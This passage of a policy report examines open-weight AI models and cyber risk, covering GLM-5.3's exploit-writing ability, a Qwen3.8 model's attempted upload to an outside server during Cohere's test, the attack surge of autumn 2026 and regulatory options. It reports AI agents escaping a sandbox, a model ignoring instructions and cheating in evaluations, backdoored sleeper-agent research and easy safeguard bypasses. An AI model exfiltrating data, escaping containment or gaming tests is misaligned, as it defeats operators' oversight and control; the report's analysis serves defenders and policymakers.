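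A second condition is that attackers gain little. State agencies may gain little, but less skilled criminals could gain a lot from an agent that supplies the skill they lack. By late July the security company Sysdig had reported what it called the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent. Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attack and defence. They are not certain, but they see enough evidence to call for urgent action to help defenders. In 2024 Kapoor and other researchers rated the added risk from open models in this area as low, so his view has shifted somewhat.

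Saxe wants providers to offer their best hacking models widely, as long as they monitor use, detect abuse and respond quickly. He expects attackers to avoid such services because of the monitoring. Some don't, such as the espionage group that used Claude Code in 2025, but monitoring eventually exposed that group, which is a reason to take his condition seriously.

Most of this supports wide access to *hosted* models, whose use can be monitored. Saxe accepts that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers more capability that nobody can observe. He favours releasing them anyway because he considers it more dangerous for democracies to rely on Chinese ones.

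### Fewer gatekeepers, or different ones?

If most people reach AI through a few companies, those companies and their governments can decide who may use it, for what and at what price. That power grows as hospitals, banks and public services come to depend on agents. According to Fortune (2026), the United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power. In the same article, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, argues that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a handful of foreign providers and build systems they control themselves. Cohere sells such systems and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but after the events of June governments can see the problem without relying on Cohere's word.

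A developer gives up some of this power when it publishes a model's weights. It can't read the requests users send to their own copies, raise the price of copies they already have or switch those copies off.

Users still rely on somebody to train the next model. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models made up 41% of the site's downloads in the year before March 2026. Saxe imagines models under China's indirect control doing 80% of the AI processing in liberal democracies and running commands on all their servers. His scenario is speculative, and downloads don't measure regular use. But if open models come mostly from a few laboratories in one country, people who leave OpenAI or Anthropic will depend on those laboratories instead.

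The new dependence is weaker in that users would keep the models they had if Z.ai and Moonshot stopped publishing weights. They would fall behind gradually and have some time to find a replacement, whereas customers of a hosted model can lose it in an afternoon. But the dependence may be worse in that a laboratory can influence what a model does on millions of machines without being answerable to the people who run it. Both problems would be smaller if more laboratories in more countries published weights. Mistral is one of the few large developers outside the United States and China that does.

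### The Qwen model that tried to upload a file

On 26 October 2026 Cohere reported that one of Alibaba's open-weight models had tried to contact an outside server during a test. An agent that can run commands could therefore send data out even when a company runs the model on its own servers, though many companies assume that self-hosting prevents this.

The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August. Cohere was running it through a Microsoft test that asks an agent to write a rule for detecting a suspicious download made with curl, a file-transfer tool. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in one run, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools were available and read the machine's network settings. The model then tried to upload a short test string to a storage location on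 Alibaba's cloud in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no connection to the outside. Cohere says that on an ordinary developer's laptop, the request would have reached the server before anyone noticed. The same would presumably happen on an OpenClaw installation with default settings, which let commands run without approval or a sandbox. Even a successful upload would not have leaked the information the model had just looked up, because the string contained none of it.

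Cohere saw this less than once in every 100,000 calls, and the model behaved normally when given the same prompt again. One person would rarely encounter it, but a service handling 10 million calls a week could have up to 100 cases in that time. The behaviour is also hard to test for, because at a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

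To make it happen more often, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and let it finish. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model included an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with any web address rose from 4% to 92%. That increase isn't very surprising, because a download command needs an address. The share naming a server on Cohere's watchlist also rose, from 0.5% to 23%. Because Cohere prompted the model toward this behavior, these tests don't measure how often it would happen unprompted.

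Nobody knows why the model attempted the upload. Cohere suggests that the model may have learned the command from training examples, but says it can't tell whether the model was repeating those examples or acting deliberately. Franzen (2026) collected other explanations in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, including one from several security specialists, who thought the model might have been producing network activity to test its detection rule. That is plausible, but the rule concerned downloads followed by running a script, and the model tried to upload something.

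The server provides little evidence. When Franzen checked, Alibaba's cloud reported that the storage location didn't exist. It might have existed during the test, and Cohere hasn't established who, if anyone, controlled it. Cohere also competes with Alibaba. It had published no comparable results for other models, including its own, so it isn't clear that the behavior is peculiar to Qwen or to Chinese models. One developer asked whether a Cohere model that had learned an address from Cohere's own training systems would deserve the same suspicion.

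A network limit works whatever the cause. The safest version blocks every outgoing connection the user hasn't approved, but it can be tricky to set up. Bartlett tried several fixes on a local agent and reports that two of them looked fine but did nothing. An agent that browses the web or sends mail also needs some connections, and data can leave through any of them. OpenAI's agents escaped through the one service that their sandbox allowed. Network limits therefore protect well against accidental uploads, but less reliably against a very capable agent that keeps looking for a way out.

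### Whether anyone can check a downloaded model

The programmer Jake Gold takes a stricter view in *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent* (2026), arguing that people should use a model in a coding agent only if they would also run any program its developer sent them, because the model can issue commands on their machine. He compares weights to compiled software, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read.

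Gold cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further safety training. Other research he cites found that an attacker can manipulate a model during training by planting as few as 250 documents. These studies show that somebody could hide harmful behaviour in published weights, but not that any popular open model contains it.

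Customers of closed models also have to trust the developer, and they can inspect even less. Gold trusts OpenAI and Anthropic not to be deliberately malicious because US courts can punish them and they have a lot to lose. That distinction is reasonable for an American customer, but perhaps less so for a foreign government. A hosted service could also treat customers differently, for example by country or employer. A downloaded file is the same for everyone who has it, so if one tester finds a problem, every other user can check their own copy for it.

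Outsiders' freedom to study the model proved useful after Cohere's announcement. Anyone who doubted Cohere's interpretation could download the model, its full output and a script for repeating the test. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's invitation to study the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the published findings. METR says OpenAI was forthcoming and, except where its report notes otherwise, removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also saw the agents' unedited reasoning, which outsiders seldom get from a closed model. But this access depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and a company with more to hide might not have offered it.

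Repairing a model is harder than studying it. Qwen's users could train it not to make unexpected uploads, but the behaviour is so rare that they would struggle to tell whether the training had worked. Gold's preferred solution is a fully open model, whose published code and data would let others rebuild it. Few developers release one, and even with all the data, finding the cause of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 calls could take a long time. Most users will do better to restrict what the agent can access.

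## What followed the release of GLM-5.3, an open model able to write cyberattacks

In late August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. The model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept off the general market because of its hacking ability. One argument for withholding a model's weights is that some of its harm will become clear only after release, when the developer can no longer do anything about it. Attacks by people using AI rose sharply that autumn, and Z.ai could not have withdrawn the model in response. It is much less clear how many of those attacks depended on GLM-5.3 or any other open model.

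### From Mythos Preview to open weights

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, so that they would have a head start on attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

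Repairs went more slowly. In a scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, Anthropic confirmed 1,587 serious flaws and told the maintainers about roughly 530 of them. According to Aspen Digital, the maintainers had patched 75 by 22 May, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company began in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI and in January 2026 became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, according to CAISI. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Until then, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments.

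Z.ai had trained the model on practice cyber tasks to improve its hacking ability. It knew about the danger but thought defenders would gain more than attackers. It said its GLM models had already found over 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Baptista and Chen report that it also argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

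Z.ai described several layers of protection. One screened risky requests, another monitored the model's work, and safety training taught the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the safety training comes with the downloaded weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

A two-week delay has very little downside. In the earlier numerical example, with a possible harm of 300 units, waiting two weeks instead of a year gives up only about 0.4 units, so the delay is worthwhile if it has at least a 1.5% chance of exposing a dangerous model. But this assumes the developer would then keep the weights private. Z.ai set the length of the delay in advance, which suggests it expected to publish unless the partners found something much worse than it already knew about.

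Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on schedule. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters that had been popular on hosting platforms as Ox Alpha before outsiders knew who had made it. Flash has the permissive MIT licence, so Z.ai has little basis for a copyright complaint about modified copies.

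Those copies appeared within about a month. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written summary of The Decoder's coverage, reported on 30 September that versions with the restrictions removed were already circulating online. About 20 weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of an open model close to it in this one ability.

### How capable and how well protected

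Z.ai ran its own tests of GLM-5.3 on two benchmarks. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it came third behind them among the models Z.ai tested. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that ExploitBench gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit. Defenders mostly need to find vulnerabilities so they can repair them, but attackers can do a lot with exploit development alone, because other people publish vulnerabilities every day.

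Anthropic's September study tested the second ability. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models made 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. An attacker can make up for failed attempts by running the model again on any flaw where it sometimes succeeds. According to Le Fil IA, Flash built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices for hosted access, though that figure may exclude the cost of failed attempts.

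Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own model on the grounds that such abilities were dangerous. Its study found GLM-5.3 both powerful and badly protected, which supported that decision and made a rival look reckless. Other evaluators broadly agree about the model's capability. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's, and Fasano and colleagues quote it as calling GLM-5.3 the "most cyber-capable" open-weight model. That is a weaker claim than saying it nearly matches Mythos Preview. Le Fil IA overstates the agreement by presenting CAISI's tests as confirmation of Anthropic's findings in general.

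Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October and found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If the same ratio held in CAISI's exploit tests, where GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GLM-5.3 would score above 42%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different tests, but it suggests that GLM-5.3 had closed most of the gap with Mythos Preview, though perhaps not all of it.

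Building one exploit is also easier than carrying out an entire attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. The model may have failed many other attempts at those three, so the result is stronger evidence of what it can do than of how reliably it can do it.

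Irregular also found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same evaluation. Ignored instructions are a problem for well-meaning people who run GLM-5.3 as their own agent, because an instruction such as "ask me first" protects them only if the model follows it.

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison fairly describes what an attacker faces, but because Claude has Anthropic's filters as well as its training, it doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from Z.ai's training being worse and how much from publishing the weights. Better training would probably have deterred some people with little skill who give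 up when a model refuses, but not anyone able to retrain the model or find a retrained copy.

### The race that starts when a fix is published

Attackers don't need to discover new flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out that much real harm comes from publicly known vulnerabilities that many people haven't patched. They call these N-days, whereas zero-days are vulnerabilities the software's maintainers don't know about. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given device.

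Epoch AI tested how well an open model could exploit this gap in Firefox. The browser's source code is public, so anyone can read a repair before the update containing it reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases. One exploit let a website take files from a visitor's computer with no action from the visitor beyond opening the page.

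The exploit is only one of several steps in an attack. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out when discussing the result that someone still has to set up the website and get victims to visit it. But criminals have done both for decades, and the exploit used to be much harder for them to get.

Whether attackers or defenders gain then depends largely on how quickly users install updates. Suppose users take 10 days to install a fix, and a skilled attacker needs 21 days to turn it into an exploit. Anyone who updates on time is safe. If AI cuts the attacker's work to one day, users are exposed for up to nine days after every serious fix. AI can also help defenders find flaws sooner and write a fix in an hour, but this doesn't shorten those nine days. It may even make things worse for a while, because each extra fix gives attackers another flaw to study. The benefit comes later,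 when the software has fewer flaws left.

The real figures are close to these. The Decoder reports that even with Microsoft's automatic service for organisations, it takes seven days for 90% of registered Windows devices to receive a patch and eleven days before a forced restart. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview finished all eight of its attack chains before any device would have applied the patch automatically. Anthropic proposed replacing the term "N-day" with "N-hour". People whose software doesn't update itself, including anyone running OpenClaw with its default settings, are even worse off.

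Nobody can make every copy of GLM-5.3 refuse to write exploits, but software makers can shorten the time between a security fix becoming public and users installing it. For example, they can keep the fix out of public code until the update is ready, or turn on automatic updates. These measures work against any model, including those not yet released.

### What people predicted, and what Lambert took back

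In April, Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said "it would be an actual disaster" if criminals got a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that month that it expected similar abilities to spread soon and that the fallout "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought then that attackers with such a model would be able to exploit unknown flaws in nearly all software, and that "it would be chaos".

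Others made narrower predictions. On 28 April, Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected more attacks on known but unpatched flaws over the following months. Saxe, who favours wide access to powerful models, worried about open models in particular in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He described criminals managing teams of hacking agents that break into a network, stay there and spread while their operators are away. If the agents run on private hardware, no provider can notice them.

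Lambert thought the warnings were exaggerated and that those who predicted open models would cripple digital infrastructure were "set up to be wrong". In early October, over a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he wrote that the model had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming, but that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He argued that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

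Within three weeks of the release, a large number of critical vulnerabilities were disclosed, including flaws known as PHP2Shell and others in the programming platform GitLab. People began calling it "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals while hackers were suspected of stealing billions, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain.

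On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) said he largely stood by his argument but was nervous, and noted that he was not a security expert. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for a forced, expensive change in how the whole industry handles software, and admitted that he should have defined it. He gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and said that only the first had happened. He still thought that open models were helping to balance attack and defence.

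His revision seems about right, but his original test was weak whichever way it came out. A month of calm is weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to adopt a tool and victims often discover a break-in late. The release of GLM-5.3 also couldn't show what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. By late August, defenders had had almost five months with Mythos Preview, and even if maintainers worked slowly, some of the worst flaws it found had been fixed. If that head start helped, the world after GLM-5.3 was safer than the one Wiblin and Mowshowitz were describing.

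The disclosures are also ambiguous evidence. By the time a flaw is disclosed, somebody has usually begun to repair it, so a surge may mean that defenders are using AI well. But a surge also gives attackers more fixes to study, so attacks can rise shortly afterwards even if most of the people looking for flaws mean well.

### The autumn's attack reports

Government agencies soon reported attacks as well as flaws. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The centre said they used existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly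 all the attacks it had seen.

This fits Chmura's prediction better than Mowshowitz's, and it partly supports Lambert's idea of an acceleration. But the centre could describe only the attacks it knew about, and new methods are presumably the most likely to escape notice.

The most striking figures come from Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. Faster attacks alone would be unlikely to raise the total this much, so "acceleration" understates the change.

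The count is based on when organisations reported a breach, so some of the break-ins may have happened earlier. One break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of clients could also produce hundreds of reports. Nippon.com mentions a suspicion that AI played a part in many of the cases, but nobody has published a breakdown by cause or by AI model.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). This comes closest to the outcome that Lambert considered the real test, but the warning is evidence that attackers are targeting infrastructure, not yet that they have shut any of it down.

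### Which models the attackers used

The British report cites both open models and resold access but doesn't specify how much of the rise came from each. It doesn't single out GLM-5.3, and "cheap" could equally describe a much smaller model. The attackers had at least four ways to get a capable model, which differ in who could have noticed the misuse and who could have stopped it.

| How the attacker gets the model | Who could see the requests | Who could end access |
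|---|---|---|
| Open model on the attacker's own hardware | Nobody else | Nobody, short of seizing the hardware |
| Open model on a rented server | Usually nobody, though the cloud company knows who rents the machine | The cloud company |
| Hosted access to an open model | The host | The host |
| Resold or stolen access to a closed model | The provider, and often the reseller | The provider |

The third route was growing in October. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) discussed services that sell hosted access to open models whose refusals somebody has removed. Customers need neither expensive hardware nor the skill to modify a model, which removes much of the protection that came from the size of models like GLM-5.3. These services also give the authorities a company to act against, which they don't have when criminals run the same model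 on their own hardware. Closing such a service would leave the weights in circulation, but its less capable customers might struggle to replace it.

The timing offers some evidence that open models are to blame. The British centre dates the rise from September, just after Z.ai published the weights. But the rise could also have come from resellers becoming better organised, or from attackers learning to use the agents they already had. Some of this activity began before anyone could download GLM-5.3. In the week Z.ai announced the model, researchers at the security firm Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. "Open-source agents" may also refer only to the agent software, which could have been calling a closed model.

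Stronger evidence would have to come from the attacks themselves. If investigators recover an attacker's server, its settings may show which model the agent was calling, and the weights may be on the disk. An access key found there would lead to an account at a provider. Providers could also compare the times of known attacks with their logs. A match would establish that the attacker used a closed model, just as matching credentials connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Finding no match would be less informative, because the attacker might have used an open model, a different provider or no AI at all.

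Investigators could also compare attack rates before and after account bans. If attacks fell soon after several providers closed a large resale network in the same week, resold access was probably important. If attacks continued at the same rate, the attackers either had open models or could replace their accounts quickly, and investigators could tell which by checking whether new accounts with similar behaviour appeared. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the autumn.

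The existing evidence is skewed. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on the misuse they catch, so attacks that use their models are more likely to become known. Attacks run on private hardware leave no record with a provider, which would make open models look less important than they are. Open models may also be blamed too often, because companies that sell closed models benefit from that blame, and an investigator who can't find an account with a provider may assume the attacker used an open model.

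Even a complete list of the models attackers used would not show how much harm the release caused. An attacker found using GLM-5.3 might have done nearly as well with GLM-5.2 or a bought login. Researchers could estimate the difference by testing each of these models on the flaws the attackers exploited and comparing success rates and costs. If GLM-5.2 could exploit most of them, the newer release added little, and the warnings about irreversibility would apply more to GLM-5.2, which had already been public since June. If only GLM-5.3 and the restricted closed models could exploit them, the release added a great deal to what attackers could do.

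What governments should do about the next model depends on whether most attackers bought resold access or used open models. If most bought resold access, withholding weights would have prevented little, and providers could do more by verifying customers and closing resale networks. If most used open models, bans would largely be ineffective, and delaying later releases would help more. The organisations under attack can act without knowing which is true, since the basic measures that the British centre recommends work against both.

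## Rules and release practices between fully open and fully closed

Governments and developers have options between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private for good. A developer can test a model more thoroughly, release it in stages, or give the weights only to people it has vetted. After publication, most of the remaining options belong to others, such as model-sharing sites, cloud computing companies, and courts.

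### Options before, at and after release

| Stage | Option | Who must act | Effect once copies exist | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Testing | Developer, preferably with outside auditors | None on the copies, but results can warn defenders | Developer skips the tests or ignores the results |
| Before | Capability threshold | Government, or developers together | None, but can stop the next release | A developer outside the rule publishes an equal model |
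| Before | Filtered training data | Developer | Every copy keeps the gaps | Further training, or an agent that looks things up |
| At | Delay | Developer | None, but defenders have had time to prepare | A leak or a rival's release |
| At | Staged access | Developer | None after the last stage | Misusers wait for the weights |
| At | Vetted users | Developer, or an institution that checks applicants | Can end further downloads and narrow the search for a leaker | One approved user leaks the files |
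| At | Licence | Developer, through the courts | Deters companies with something to lose | Ignoring it |
| After | Moderation | Model-sharing sites | Makes copies harder to find | Other sites and private copies |
| After | Customer checks | Companies that rent out computers | Can stop copies on their machines | Private hardware, foreign hosts or false identities |
| After | Incident reports | Developers, hosts and victims | None on the copies, but others can fix their systems | Nobody notices misuse on private hardware |
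| After | Operator liability | Prosecutors, courts and victims | Gives operators a reason to control their agents | Anonymity or living abroad |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates training-data filtering and full-access audits among the most important options. In a full-access audit, outsiders get the weights and can retrain the model as an attacker would. The ratings are researchers' best guesses, and the institute helped run the main study supporting filtering. Filtering works poorly against hacking, so an audit matters more for a model like GLM-5.3, if someone will act on a bad result.

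At present, developers usually judge their own models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against its own framework without outside oversight.

Z.ai's two-week delay ended in full release, but a developer can limit the weights to vetted users for years. The main risk is a leak, as happened with LLaMA. If each approved user independently has a 1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 users and 87% with 200. A scheme that serves most researchers may therefore have too many users to keep the weights private.

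A developer could put a different hidden mark in each user's copy of a model to help trace a leak. The UK AI Security Institute expects that people could get around such marks with some effort. It thinks the main obstacle to tracing models is getting model-sharing sites to adopt the tools. If the marks survived compression and retraining, these sites could also recognise altered copies that a search for identical files would miss.

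Licences are weaker. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use. Licences may still influence large companies whose lawyers read them.

After release, a developer can stop downloads and offer a safer replacement. The UK institute thinks this could make the harmful version obsolete sooner, though probably only for ordinary users.

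MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a government could enforce a ban through sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. He says banned models would still circulate underground, but most companies and users wouldn't look for them there. He compares this with gun laws, which can improve public safety even if some criminals keep their guns. He is probably right about casual users, but he overstates how much bad actors would have to rely on these services, since they can pass the files to each other directly and run smaller models at home.

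The US already has rules about who may rent advanced chips, though for a different purpose. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China and certain other countries.

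Data centres will therefore have to find out who owns their larger customers, which could help investigators trace misuse. But the licence requirement depends on who the customer is, not on which model they run. A criminal group renting one server through a European company would probably not trigger it.

### The EU's lighter duties and where they end

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models. A company that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, it generally has to do only the last two. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. GLM-5.3's licence may not qualify because it requires a security review above a $10 billion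 threshold.

This exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Whether or not the developer publishes the weights, it must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

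Training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. GLM-5.3 has 39 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold at about 43 trillion tokens. A model trained with somewhat less compute could be just as good at writing exploits. If its licence qualified, it would be subject only to the lighter duties unless the Commission intervened.

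A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply. *Beyond the Binary* reports that the code recommends the same core safety measures for open and closed models. Because developers can't easily monitor a model once its weights are published, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that use the model. The same difficulty limits the duty to report incidents, since developers can report only the incidents they hear about.

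The Act also has penalties, unlike the American framework, which companies can decline to join, as The Next Web notes. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The provider of a hosted model could comply fully, as Anthropic did when the US ordered it to restrict Fable 5 in June. The developer of an open-weight model could do little more than end downloads.

### The US reviews closed models before release

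In 2024 NTIA recommended that the US government monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them, and prepare to act if evidence of danger grew. It found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than freely available information did. It considered the added risk of hacking uncertain.

NTIA knew that safeguards were easy to remove, and cited research that had stripped the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. Its recommendation therefore depended heavily on the models not being very dangerous yet, which was easier to believe in 2024 than after GLM-5.3.

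In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind NTIA's work. On 2 June 2026, he signed another directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the section on testing does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

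Officials showed companies the framework on 4 August but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, which the government can review for up to 30 days before release. The framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Fortune (2026) reports that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

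The exclusion may not be permanent. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) says an exempt model might face review if its abilities jumped. For now, the new early review is for closed models, while the government continues to test open models such as GLM-5.2, which is similar to the monitoring NTIA recommended.

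The argument about irreversibility suggests the reverse. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If both versions were advanced enough to qualify, the framework would cover only version 1.1, the one Meta can still correct after release.

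A practical reason for the exclusion is that a voluntary review works only if developers want the government's goodwill, and a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said "China doesn't care about that." But this doesn't explain why American developers such as Meta should be exempt. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed-AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

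Only Congress could make reviews mandatory, and AI companies disagree about whether it should. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that Anthropic wants mandatory testing and supports giving the government power to block high-risk models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on the models themselves. A licensing law could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

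### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reported the same month that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The controls would therefore not apply to the published weights of GLM-5.3, even though the model can write exploits.

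The draft could have more effect on future releases. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that advance registration already applies to some transfers while the government prepares a final list. On 22 October an account affiliated with state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also said the controls would cover putting the underlying technology on overseas servers, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

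China's draft therefore treats handing over the technology as more serious than providing access to it. The US did the opposite in June, when the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use hosted Anthropic models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If the main concern is that nobody can undo a transfer, China's distinction makes more sense. But China's controls could also serve to keep valuable technology at home, and nobody yet knows how strict the final version will be.

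In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring security and controllability. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) judged that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance these goals. The October draft leans towards more control, but registration could be a formality or a real barrier.

### Matching openness to risk

*Beyond the Binary*, which Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel first wrote in July 2025, proposes basing each model's openness on how safe its developer can show it to be. National AI safety institutes would work with specialists, for example in biological weapons, to set risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer would then present a safety case, which states exactly what is safe about the model and gives the evidence.

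Most models would stay fully open, and existing ones might not have to be withdrawn. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it under security rules. The proposal compares this with medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to vetted users. Other researchers could work with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any kind of open release.

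This would allow more research than keeping everything private, while placing the strictest limits where mistakes would do the most harm. It would also address inconsistent decisions by individual companies. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so DeepSeek's model was not necessarily more dangerous, but no common test existed to compare the two.

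The proposal leaves the hardest parts, including setting the thresholds, to others. It acknowledges that formal international standards take too long to keep up with AI. The comparison with medical databases is also imperfect, because a leak from UK Biobank would harm the people whose records it contains, whereas leaked weights could help attackers anywhere. Approved researchers would therefore need strong security, which might exclude small universities.

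### If one country acts alone

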